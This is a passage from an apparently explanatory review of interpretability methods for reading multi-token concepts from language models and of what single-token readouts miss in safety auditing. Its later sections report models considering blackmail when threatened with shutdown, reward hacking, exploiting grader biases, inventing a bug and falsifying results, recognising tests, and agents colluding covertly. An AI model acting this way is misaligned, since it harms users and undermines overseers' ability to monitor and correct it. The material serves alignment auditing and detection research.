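where $\sigma_{\text{word}}$ measures how much words differ from one another and $\sigma_{\text{sentence}}$ how much results for the same word vary between sentences. Take 50 words in 100 sentences each, with invented values of 0.2 and 0.3 for the two spreads. The standard error is about 0.029. Treating the 5,000 measurements as independent would give 0.005, which makes the result look more than five times as precise as it is. Adding more sentences would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 50 words.

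## How can a multi-token concept be read out, probed or changed?

Multi-token concepts such as *photosynthesis* and *black hole* have no row of their own in the unembedding matrix, so a researcher who studies them has to decide what to measure. The simplest methods select or average the vectors the model produces as it reads the concept's name. Other methods build a new direction for the whole concept, or have a language model describe a vector in words. Methods that build whole-concept directions currently have the best experimental support, but even they often miss a concept unless the researcher already knows its name.

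### Selecting or averaging token vectors

Pooling turns the several vectors of a name into one, usually by taking the first token's vector, the last token's vector or the average. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token has access to the whole name. For example, the vector at *black* is the same whether *hole* or *coffee* follows. However, the last token's vector may lack some of the detail held at earlier positions.

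An average of input embeddings or unembedding rows loses the order of the tokens, so *black hole* and *hole black* have the same average. Averages of vectors from later layers differ between the two phrases, because each vector also reflects the tokens before it.

In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) compared nine pooling methods in nine languages. They trained small probes on two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict grammatical features such as the case of a Finnish noun. The table shows the probes' accuracy in some of the most extreme cases.

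| Feature | Model | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | mBERT | 33.0% | 90.7% |
| Finnish noun case | XLM-RoBERTa | 49.6% | 94.4% |
| Czech adjective gender | mBERT | 41.5% | 77.1% |
| German noun gender | XLM-RoBERTa | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| Arabic noun case | mBERT | 76.5% | 73.3% |

Both models read text in both directions, so even the first token had access to the rest of the word. The last token probably did better because Finnish and Czech mark these features with endings. Arabic case endings often disappear in modern usage. Ács and colleagues suggest the first token may then be more useful because it is closest to the preceding word, which could be a preposition. When they let a probe learn how to weight the tokens, it gave the last one the most weight for more than 80% of words. The choice of token made little difference for recognising named entities.

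*Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for grammar. In mT5, probes on the last token were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for probes on the average. The gap was almost as large for ByT5, a related model that reads single bytes.

These results may not apply to meaning. In the entity experiments described earlier, averaging worked about as well as using the last token for telling entities apart, and sometimes better for recovering the exact name. The last token is a reasonable default, but a researcher should check whether using the average changes the conclusion.

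Pooling also requires the concept's name to appear in the text, so it can't detect a concept that the model infers, such as *black hole* in a prompt that describes one without naming it.

### Words as ordered matrices

Valois and colleagues avoid the loss of order by keeping the token vectors separate. They represent a word as a frame, which is a matrix with one column for each token's unembedding vector:

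$$\mathbf{W} = \big(u(w_1)\;\; u(w_2)\;\; \dots\;\; u(w_k)\big).$$

*Admit* (*ad* + *mit*) and the Spanish *mitad* (*mit* + *ad*) therefore have different frames, although their averages are the same. To compare a word $A$ of $k_1$ tokens with a word $B$ of $k_2$ tokens, Valois and colleagues compute

$$\rho(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{\min(k_1,k_2)} a_j^\top M\, b_j}{\sqrt{k_1 k_2}},$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the columns, scaled to length one, and $M$ is the same inverse covariance matrix as in the single-token method. A concept is then the frame with the smallest total squared distance to the frames of a set of words. This covers concepts such as *vegetarian*, which has no single-token words. Using the multilingual WordNet, the researchers built more than 100,000 of these concept frames.

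The formula compares first tokens with first tokens and second tokens with second tokens, so the score depends on where the tokenizer splits each word. Two synonyms may have unrelated tokens in the same position. A one-token word and a two-token word also can never score above $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, however close their meanings are.

The evidence for frames is fairly weak. Valois and colleagues report that over 99% of words have linearly independent token vectors, which their definition of a frame requires. But a few different vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost always be independent. They also report that words project positively onto their own concept frames, while random frames project close to zero. Each concept frame is computed from those same words, so some positive projection is expected.

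Frames can also steer a model's output. Concept-guided decoding takes the model's $k$ most likely next tokens and selects the one whose resulting internal vectors correlate best with a chosen concept frame. If the top three tokens after "I like" are *beef*, *football* and *fruits*, guidance towards *vegetarian* selects *fruits*.

Valois and colleagues tested this on several model families, using the difference between the concepts *woman* and *man*. Without guidance, text from Llama 3.1 70B drifted towards *man*. Guidance counteracted the drift, and its effect grew with $k$, although high values of $k$ could make the text incoherent. They measured success by the same projection that the algorithm maximises, so an increase was almost guaranteed. A better test would have people, or a separate classifier, judge whether the text had changed as intended.

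A more basic limitation for interpretability is that frames describe how the model outputs tokens but not how it processes the word. The frame for *black hole* combines the output vectors for *black* and *hole*, and contains nothing the model computes when it processes the two words together.

### Directions for a fixed list of words

The template lens builds one direction for each word from the model's own internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it in an appendix, as an extension of the J-lens. The researchers began with a list of roughly 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, they asked Claude to write short passages on varied topics that lead up to $w$ and stop just before it, without using the word anywhere. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its vectors at the final position of each, which gave a mean vector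 $\mu_w(\ell)$ for every layer $\ell$. The template is

$$t_w(\ell) = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\big(\mu_w(\ell) - \mu(\ell)\big),$$

where $\mu(\ell)$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ are the mean and covariance over the passages for all words, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting $\mu(\ell)$ removes whatever the passages have in common. The inverse covariance matrix then reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot regardless of the word. This gives the direction that standard linear discriminant analysis would use to tell apart passages leading up to $w$ and passages leading up to other words.

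The method avoids the choice between a word's first token, its last token and an average over its tokens, because the word is never in the model's input. The only relevant position is the one just before the word would begin.

A result from statistics, Stein's lemma, explains why a template might resemble a J-lens direction. If $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a smooth function, then

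$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big].$$

Let $x$ be the internal vector and $g(x)$ the probability that the model outputs $w$ next. The left side is how much a small change in the vector changes that probability, on average, which is close to what the J-lens measures for a single token. The right side corresponds to the template. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions don't hold exactly, since internal vectors are not normally distributed and the next word depends on more than one vector.

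In one example, the model has to infer *photosynthesis* as an unspoken intermediate step. The J-lens yields at best the fragment *phot*, while the template lens ranks the full word near the top. In another, the model answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap also worked. Neither swap worked with the J-lens directions for the first tokens, *tch* and *beeth*.

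The appendix also compares results by token count, which the paper's main experiments could not do. On 126 prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse as concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The same pattern appeared in 112 swaps, 59 of which involved multi-token concepts. The J-lens's failures on multi-token concepts therefore seem to come largely from the lens itself, since the template lens could find and change the same kind of concept in the same model.

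In early layers, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate concept. The tuned lens, which is also fitted to predict what the model will say, has the same flaw. At the last layer, the model's actual next word was among the template lens's top ten templates only 67% of the time, even when the researchers counted only cases where that word was on the list. A few words also ranked highly on many unrelated texts, and the researchers removed them.

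A fixed list of common words also brings back some of the frequency bias of the single-token filter, because rare technical terms are missing unless someone adds them. Each addition requires a few hundred runs of the model. Later versions include more names and phrases. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lens files, has a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,174 entries, including *ice cream* and *New Zealand*, and an extended version that adds 557 phrases.

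### Phrases without a fixed list

The same appendix describes the oracle lens, which can output phrases that nobody listed in advance. The researchers first train a reconstructor, a model that turns any phrase into an estimate of its template vector. They then train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given internal vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors, with no negative weights, is close to the original vector.

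In the researchers' tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle usually produced ten four-token phrases. For some faulty code, these included *delete keys while iterating*, which describes the bug, and *TypeError: dictionary changed*, which describes the error it would cause. Both would be hard to express as a list of single tokens.

Most of the phrases look like predictions of upcoming text, but at punctuation marks and line breaks they are often comments on the situation. The model's own continuations at these positions contained no such comments. The researchers suggest that the vectors themselves contain different kinds of information at different positions.

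On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the model's vectors, after rescaling to even out the directions. A low figure is not necessarily a failure, since the method aims to capture only what the model could put into words. But it makes the absence of a phrase poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

The main practical obstacle is compute. Gong and colleagues estimate that training an oracle lens for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 GPU. They extrapolated this from partial training runs.

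### Proposing candidates and then scoring them

Gong and colleagues designed Concept Lens to find multi-token concepts without a fixed list or newly trained models. It works in three steps:

1. **Proposing candidates.** The J-lens ranks tokens for the vector under study. The method takes up to 20 possible first tokens from each of three ranges (ranks 1–20, 21–50 and 51–100), shows the model the original prompt again, and has it complete each token into a concept of at most four tokens. It keeps up to 25 candidates per layer.
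2. **Deriving a vector.** For each candidate $C$, the model reads a fixed carrier prompt that asks it to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The method takes the vectors from the sentence about Paris, because traces of the concept remain there.
3. **Scoring.** The method compares each candidate's vector with the original one and ranks candidates and ordinary vocabulary tokens in a single list.

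The vector in the second step is a weighted average,

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big),$$

where $h_t(C)$ is the model's vector at position $t$ in the carrier prompt and $\mu_t$ is the average vector at that position over many concepts. Subtracting $\mu_t$ removes what the sentence about Paris contributes in every case. The weights $\alpha_t$ favour positions whose vectors agree best with known J-lens directions. If the carrier vector comes from a different layer, the method looks for a vector at the layer under study that has nearly the same effect through the J-lens. With $v_C$ and the original vector $h$ at the same layer, the order of the candidates depends on

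$$\cos\big(N(J_\ell v_C),\; N(J_\ell h)\big),$$

where $N$ is the model's final normalisation.

The first step relies on the model's ability to complete a concept from its first token. When Gong and colleagues supplied the correct first token along with the prompt, the models produced the rest of the name exactly in 89.9% of cases.

To test the second step, they took 500 single-token words, split each in two (*airport* became *air* + *port*), and derived a vector from the split form. They checked which of the 500 words had the J-lens direction most similar to that vector. Across five models, the original word came first 98.0 to 99.8% of the time. Using the J-lens direction of the first piece instead gave 29.0 to 58.2%, and averaging the directions of both pieces gave 23.4 to 66.8%.

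These near-perfect scores cover only words that pass a strict version of the single-token filter, since each word had to be one token in all five models. Gong and colleagues also used 300 words of the same kind to set the weights $\alpha_t$. The test therefore shows that the method can recover common words from artificial splits, but not that it derives equally good vectors for *myocardial infarction*.

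Gong and colleagues also tested real multi-token concepts, using 37 pairs that share a first token and prompts that imply each concept. They counted a pair as separated only if both prompts favoured the right concept. Concept Lens separated 19 to 26 of the 37 pairs, depending on the model. In the three smaller models, it separated 22, 26 and 19 pairs, while averaging the token directions separated 18, 7 and 7. The derived vectors therefore contain more than the individual tokens do, but they are far less reliable here than in the test with split words.

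### How well Concept Lens finds hidden concepts

The main evaluation used the 2,400 multi-token prompts mentioned earlier, which describe a concept without naming it. Gong and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at at least one middle layer. They ran Concept Lens with both the J-lens and the R-lens, a variant that Blank, Bhatia and Nanda introduced in August 2026.

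The R-lens simplifies the calculation of the Jacobian, which works backwards through the later layers, by treating some factors, such as the normalisation scale, as constants. It leaves the model's normal computation unchanged. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, this simplification gives cleaner readings in early layers.

For comparison, Gong and colleagues built their own template lens with 38,400 concepts, about three times as many as the original. The table shows averages over the five models. A swap counts as clean if, after the researchers replaced one concept with another, the model's top ten included the new concept's answer but not the old concept's answer.

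| Measure | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right concept among the candidates | 43.5% | 61.7% | 25.7% |
| Right concept in the top ten | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% |
| Right concept in the top ten when supplied | 89.0% | 89.9% | 74.0% |
| Clean swaps | 39.8% | 41.5% | 5.0% |

Most failures happened because the list of candidates didn't include the right concept. Adding it made all three methods do much better and almost eliminated the difference between the J-lens and the R-lens. The R-lens therefore seems to help mainly by giving better evidence about the first token. The template lens did poorly largely because its list contained only about a quarter of the concepts.

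A place in the top ten is a lenient standard, especially with several layers to choose from. In a stricter test, Gong and colleagues used one fixed layer and ranked only the proposed concepts, at most 50 per prompt. The right concept was in the top ten in 61 to 88% of cases but came first in only 5 to 13%.

The model is also given the original prompt again when it proposes candidates, so it can infer the answer from the text. When Gong and colleagues removed the first-token clue, the model still proposed the right concept for 43 to 71% of prompts. Qwen3.6-27B did better without the clue than with it. A plausible candidate is therefore no evidence that the concept was present in the original vector.

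Only the scoring step can provide that evidence, and its advantage over guessing was sometimes small. In one comparison, the researchers ranked the same candidates by how likely the model was to write them after the prompt, without using the original vector. For Llama 3.3 70B, this ranking put the right concept in the top ten 88.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for Concept Lens. Concept Lens could also use its best result from many layers, while the likelihood ranking had one attempt. For Llama 3.1 8B, Concept Lens had a much larger advantage, with 98.3% compared with 70.6%.

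In a more convincing test, Gong and colleagues took pairs of prompts that imply different concepts and swapped their internal vectors, keeping everything else the same, including the list of candidates. The share of prompts with the right concept in the top ten fell from 61–88% to 1–11%. A ranking based only on the text would not have changed, so the scores depend on the vector.

### Changing a multi-token concept

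Swaps test whether the model uses the direction a method found. For each pair of prompts, Gong and colleagues removed the original concept's direction from the last 12 positions of the prompt and added the other concept's direction near the end. They did this at several layers and set the strength of the addition from the model's activity on the other prompt, rather than tuning it to produce the desired answer.

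The new answer reached the top ten in 28 to 61% of trials, depending on the model and the lens. The rate of clean swaps ranged from 16% in Qwen3.6-27B to 59% in Llama 3.3 70B. Random directions of the same strength almost never produced a clean swap. Removing the old concept without adding a new one often suppressed the old answer but rarely produced the new answer, as expected if the two directions stand for different concepts.

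The template lens's 5% is hard to reconcile with the successful swaps in the original appendix. Gong and colleagues used different models, their own word list and a different way of editing the vectors, so the low figure could be due to their version of the method. A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same model, each with its own team's preferred settings.

Concept Lens takes little compute to set up once a J-lens or R-lens exists. Setting the weights for 52 layers of Qwen3.6-27B takes at most 0.1 A100-hours. Gong and colleagues report 20 to 30 A100-hours for their template lens, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for having another model write the passages. Concept Lens is slower at reading a new prompt, taking about 4.4 seconds compared with 0.56 for the template lens, because it has to derive a vector for each candidate during the reading.

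Gong and colleagues also compared Concept Lens with a public oracle lens, but the comparison gives little evidence about which is better. They could test only one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the layers where first tokens become easy to read. Each method named the right concept for fewer than 3% of prompts.

Multi-token readouts may still reveal distinctions that the model's answer does not show. In one selected example, Llama 3.1 8B answers "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but Concept Lens ranks *youngest person* highly for the first and *contradiction between the statements* highly for the second. The contradiction phrase could have come from the model's second reading of the puzzle, but its high rank depends on the original vector, which suggests that the model had represented the conflict.

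### Descriptions in free text

Researchers can also use Patchscopes, the method that Kaplan and colleagues used to have a model repeat split words, to answer more general questions. They copy an internal vector from a source prompt into a placeholder in a second prompt and let the model write a reply. For a multi-token name, they can use several placeholders and copy the vector at each token. The method takes little preparation and doesn't limit the length of the answer.

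The model may answer from a word's usual associations instead of from the source prompt. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models source prompts that mention, for example, a purple broccoli. They then copied the vector for *broccoli* into a question that asks whether the colour of the placeholder is green or purple, and the model answered "green".

They tested this systematically in four models. Without context, the model strongly preferred one colour for some objects and had no clear preference for others. The models gave the colour in the source prompt less often for the first group, by 11.84 to 28.47% depending on the model and 18.84% on average. The two groups consist of different objects, and a vector may not always contain the unusual colour. Still, the result shows that a fluent and plausible answer can come from word associations.

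The proposed correction asks the same question twice, once with the copied vector and once with the ordinary word *broccoli*. The second version shows what the model would say from association alone. If $l(y)$ and $l^*(y)$ are the scores for an answer $y$ in the two versions, the corrected probability is

$$p(y) \propto \exp\big((1+\alpha)\,l(y) - \alpha\,l^*(y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This improved performance by up to 33% in relative terms. It needs an ordinary word to put in the second question, however, so it is harder to apply when the researcher doesn't know what the vector represents.

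In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model, the verbalizer, describes an internal vector in ordinary English, and another, the reconstructor, checks the description by trying to recover the vector from it. The reconstructor is a copy of the original model without the layers after the one under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). Both models first train on vectors paired with Claude's summaries of the text before them, because training was unstable without this step. Further training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the vector.

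Good reconstruction is poor evidence that a description is accurate, because the two models train together and can learn a private code in which a false statement reliably identifies a particular vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an NLA started from implausible claims. After full training, it explained 68% of the variation in the model's vectors, compared with 70% for a normal NLA.

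Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes were better at classifying the same vectors. Chalnev concluded that the high retrieval rate mostly confirms that the training loop works, not that the descriptions are good.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They combined vectors in the style of *king* − *man* + *woman* and had NLAs describe the resulting vector. The descriptions mostly named the expected target and rarely mentioned the subtracted word, which would be unlikely if they were purely a code with no relation to meaning. An NLA also worked without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, and reconstruction became noticeably worse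 only for the largest of the four models.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tried to reduce false claims by changing the training goal in a method called Flow-NLA. A standard NLA has to recover a single vector, whereas Flow-NLA rewards a description for narrowing the range of vectors it could fit. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA slowed the growth of unsupported claims during training while keeping the benefits of reconstruction.

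The oracle lens addresses the same problem differently. Its reconstructor first learns to produce template vectors and then stays fixed, so it can't adapt to false phrases from the oracle. The researchers suspect that this makes invented content less likely but the reconstruction less complete.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the researcher already knows. If the concept's name appears in the text, a pooled vector is usually enough. If the researcher has a list of concepts that the model may be inferring, the template lens or the scoring step of Concept Lens is more suitable, since both provide a direction to test with a swap. Free-text methods are most useful when there is no list, because they generate hypotheses that the researcher can then check with a method that scores or changes the concept.

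| Method | Concepts covered | Preparation | Can the researcher test cause and effect? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Names that appear in the text | Almost none | Yes, by patching the vectors | Can lose order or detail, and misses inferred concepts |
| Frames | Any word or name | Low, given a word list | Only by steering the choice of output tokens | Ignores how the model processes the word |
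| Template lens | A fixed list, about 12,700 words at first | A few hundred passages per word | Yes, with swaps | Misses anything not on the list |
| Oracle lens | Free phrases | An estimated 2,000–4,000 A100-hours per layer | In principle, since each phrase has a direction | Expensive, and captures only part of the vector |
| Concept Lens | Proposed concepts of up to four tokens | At most 0.1 A100-hours, given a J-lens or R-lens | Yes, with swaps | Often fails to propose the right concept |
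| Patchscopes | Free text | Almost none | Not from the description alone | Word associations can override the vector |
| Natural language autoencoders | Free text | Training two models | In principle, by reconstructing a vector from edited text | Can identify a vector with a false description |

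## What can the filter hide in safety research?

In the cases documented so far, restricting a readout to single tokens has mostly hidden the specific name of a dangerous concept but left some other signs of it visible. Most of the evidence comes from alignment auditing, in which researchers check whether a model is considering something its output does not reveal, such as deceiving the user. What they miss depends on how they read the tokens, because a person can guess that *black* is the start of *blackmail*, but a program that searches for the exact word finds nothing.

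### Blackmail and prompt injection

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, researchers applied the J-lens, which ranks the single tokens a model is disposed to output. The readout included *leverage*, *scandal* and *black* during the emails about the affair, and *leverage*, *threatening*, *murder* and *solution* by the end of the prompt.

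At one position, the top J-lens entries were the fragments *black* and *ext*, which is probably the start of *extortion*. The template lens, which has directions for whole words, showed *blackmail*. The fragments mean little alone, but anyone who has read the emails can work out what they refer to.

An automatic check for the token *blackmail* would miss this case. Adding *black* to the keywords would catch it but would also flag many unrelated conversations, such as those about coffee or clothes.

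Even the full word leaves some doubt, because a model could represent *blackmail* when it is considering the act or merely noticing that someone else could do it. For the same scenario, the oracle lens, which produces short phrases, gave *blackmail him by revealing* and *personal leverage over him*, which come closer to describing a plan.

In the prompt-injection case, an AI auditing agent that was testing Claude Opus 4.5 told it to search for anything it was curious about. The agent then returned made-up search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus ignored these results and reported invented research progress instead. Within the search results, the J-lens showed *fake*, *injection*, *false*, *prompt*, *fraud*, *poison* and the Chinese character for "fake", which suggests that Opus took the results for an attack.

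A reader can recognize "prompt injection" from the separate words *prompt* and *injection*, but a program could do so only if someone had thought of that combination in advance. Either word alone is a poor signal because *injection* also has a medical meaning, and *prompt* also appeared in another of the paper's experiments when an ordinary model was about to write code.

### Common words as substitutes

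Common words with related meanings often appear even when the specific concept has no token of its own. The table shows five examples from the same paper.

| Situation | Specific concept | Some of the tokens in the J-lens readout |
|---|---|---|
| An executive with a secret plans to shut the model down | Blackmail | *black*, *leverage*, *threatening* |
| The model receives made-up search results | Prompt injection | *prompt*, *injection*, *fake* |
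| A model trained to cheat on coding tasks receives an ordinary request | Reward hacking | *fake*, *secretly*, *trick* |
| A model trained to exploit its graders' biases receives an ordinary request | Reward-model bias | *reward*, *bias* |
| The model edits a score file instead of improving the system | Falsifying results | *manipulation*, *realistic* |

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The model in the third row was trained first on documents describing such cheats and then on coding tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often *fake*, *trick*, *fraud*, *secretly*, *hidden* and their variants appeared among the top ten tokens.

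One prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on. When the researchers made the response begin with "I", words such as *fake*, *secretly* and *fraud* dominated the readout at that position. In a comparison model without this training, the readout contained *code*, *request* and *prompt*. Across all 40 prompts, the comparison model showed essentially none of the deception words there. The deception words already appeared after training on the documents alone, and later safety training only partly removed them.

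The model in the fourth row had learned that reward models, the automated graders used in training, have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. It had also learned to exploit these biases without telling the user. *Reward* and *bias* appeared among its top 25 tokens even on unrelated prompts, but never among the comparison model's. These two common tokens describe the hidden objective quite well, although the term *reward model* has two words.

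The last row comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which researchers had not deliberately trained to misbehave. In another case from that audit, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. *Panic* appeared as it changed its plan, and *fake* appeared as it wrote about adding the bug.

These examples are good evidence that a token-based lens can reveal misbehaviour without naming it precisely. They don't show how often it succeeds, because researchers are more likely to present striking readouts than uninformative ones. The researchers also caution that a plan may not appear clearly in the readout if its central concept has no single-token name.

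A substitute can also be too general to show what the model is doing. *Fake* appeared when a model suspected that the blackmail scenario was artificial, when it distrusted search results, and when it was inventing a bug itself. The model seems to have noticed a deception in the first two cases, but it was committing one in the third. Researchers who count occurrences of *fake* need to look at the context to tell these cases apart.

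### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it would in real use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a simple score for this kind of evaluation awareness, based on the words *fictional* and *simulation*. At each layer, the score is

$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w \in \{\textit{fictional},\,\textit{simulation}\}} \log p_\ell(w) \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c \in C} \log p_\ell(c),$$

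where $p_\ell$ is the probability from the J-lens and $C$ is a set of 100 unrelated control words, such as *recipe* and *guitar*. The researchers then average $s_\ell$ over the middle layers. Subtracting the control words removes changes that affect all words equally. The control list includes the fragment *bicycl*, so it too reflects how the tokenizer splits words.

The researchers compared this score with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe internal vectors in ordinary English. In transcripts from audits of Opus 4.6, NLAs had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions as showing awareness that the model did not express. The score separated these from 594 other positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

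This is a good result for a score based on two words, but the score would not be a reliable alarm by itself. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the other positions in the full set would produce about 4,700 false alarms and at most 198 correct detections. The NLA flags may also contain mistakes, since NLAs sometimes give false descriptions.

Other checks support the score. It rose when the researchers pushed the model's internal vectors towards the idea of a test. When they rewrote evaluation prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all 11 sets of prompts, and the fall was statistically significant for eight. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions and 10 scored higher than real chat conversations.

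A low score is harder to interpret. The model may not suspect a test, or it may represent its suspicion in terms other than *fictional* and *simulation*. The researchers expect that adding more words would improve the score and that a language model could help by filtering out irrelevant cases, such as a discussion of novels that activates *fictional*.

### Choosing indicator words from the token list

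In a related experiment, the researchers took the tokens that had reached the top 20 somewhere in six versions of the blackmail prompt and chose 28 that clearly indicated an artificial situation. The list includes whole words such as *scenario* and *benchmark*, and fragments such as *fict*, *hypoth* and *artific*.

The researchers then removed the directions for these tokens from Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. The share of responses in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The drop is partly expected, because removing the direction for *simulation* could simply make the word harder to write. The rise in blackmail is more informative, although a model that cannot write down its suspicion may reason differently as a result.

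Choosing words from actual readouts, rather than guessing them, can turn up tokens that few people would think to include, such as *hypoth*. But the method can select only from the tokenizer's vocabulary, so a phrase such as *test environment* could enter the list only in pieces. The researchers kept only tokens with a clear meaning, and *environment* alone probably wouldn't qualify. A list based on one scenario may also work less well in others.

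Another experiment suggests that such a list can cover only part of what a model uses. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted, which made it more honest even when nobody interrupted it. Its score on a deception test, where lower is better, fell from 0.38 to 0.05. When they removed 63 token directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose only to 0.23. They suggest that the remaining improvement may depend on concepts outside their list or on changes the lens does not capture. On a second honesty test, removing 176 tokens reversed almost all of the improvement.

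### Letting an AI system read the tokens

An automatic audit does not have to rely on keywords. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tested an AI investigator that received the top 25 J-lens tokens at any position it chose. It was instructed to look for groups of related words, much as a human reader would, instead of one exact term.

The investigator assessed 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 represented internally in six transcripts. A language model scored each assessment from 0 to 10, with half the points for the answer and half for the evidence. In four of the six cases, the investigator scored about as well with the J-lens as it did with NLA descriptions, including one in which Opus 4.6 silently corrected a faulty calculator and one in which it planned a rhyme.

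The J-lens did much worse in the other two cases:

- **Reward hacking (4.5 against 10.0).** The model saw a function that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. It answered 42. One claim concerned whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The J-lens showed *reward*, *contestant* and *rejection*, which the investigator considered too ambiguous.
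- **Language switching (6.0 against 9.9).** A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before the word *vodka* appeared. The J-lens showed no specifically Russian tokens that early, so the investigator rejected the claim.

The researchers did not show that token limits caused either gap. In the first case, an entry for *reward hacking* might have helped, but the claim was about how the model understood its own answer, and a list of concepts, even with longer names, does not show how those concepts are related. In the second case, a missing token is unlikely to be the cause, because *Russian* is a common word and probably has its own token.

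The comparison also favours NLAs because the reference answers came from the NLA study. If an NLA falsely described the user as Russian and the human analysts accepted this, the J-lens would score lower for not matching that answer. The investigator also received J-lens tokens from only one layer, so it could have missed a concept that was readable at another. Researchers could test the effect of the single-token limit more directly by giving the same investigator multi-token readouts, such as those from Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens, for the same transcripts.

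### Token rules in a study of collusion

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) used the J-lens to study AI agents secretly instructed to work together against their assigned task. They give an unusually clear rule for matching tokens to concepts. A token matches if it equals a word on their list, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, so *Fraud* and *fraud* count as the same word with or without a leading space.

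Their lists also contain fragments such as *misunder* and *apolog*, and Chinese words such as 误导 ("mislead"). These partly make up for missing whole-word tokens and catch concepts that an English keyword list would miss. But someone still has to recognise each fragment and decide what it stands for.

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 of 100 colluding agents had a token for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readouts just before replying, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents under honest instructions. The true difference may be smaller, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose those tokens from the colluding agents' readouts at that position.

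The results for each concept also depend on which words are grouped under it. Only 14 colluding agents had a token for concealment, but that list has three entries: *unflagged*, *unauthorized* and a Chinese term. *Secretly* and *hidden* are on the misrepresentation list instead. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the agents rarely represented concealment.

In a separate experiment, Molinari and Bettineschi tested how well a fixed list of 18 words, including *covert*, *cheat* and *scheme*, could detect collusion. They compared it with J-PACT, which needs no list and looks for tokens that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the other agents. The table shows the average AUROC across four models.

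| Scenarios | Fixed word list | J-PACT | Probe trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with similar roles | 0.745 | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.652 | 0.519 | 0.729 |
| Hidden signals in a card game | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

J-PACT and the word list both use single-token directions, so J-PACT's advantage in the first row does not come from reading multi-token concepts. J-PACT may do better because it doesn't need a list of words chosen in advance, or because it compares agents with each other. When agents have different roles, honest pairs also share concepts related to their work, and J-PACT performs close to chance.

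### Introspection tests

Introspection tests check whether a model can report a concept that researchers have added to its internal vectors. Some use words that a strict single-token filter would probably remove. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses vectors for 50 concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduces the list, which includes *amphitheaters*, *kaleidoscopes* and *xylophones*, and adds 771 concepts. The added concepts had to be "single common English nouns", a rule that doesn't limit the number of tokens in each word.

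These tests can include split words because the usual method of making the vectors works for a name of any length. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes this method, which takes the model's vector at the last token of "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracts an average over other words. The study also uses groups of ten candidate tokens, but these mark the positions where a concept might have been added, not the concepts themselves.

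A researcher who adds a J-lens direction can only choose concepts that have their own token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* added directions for 100 such concepts, and the model reported the added concept in most trials.

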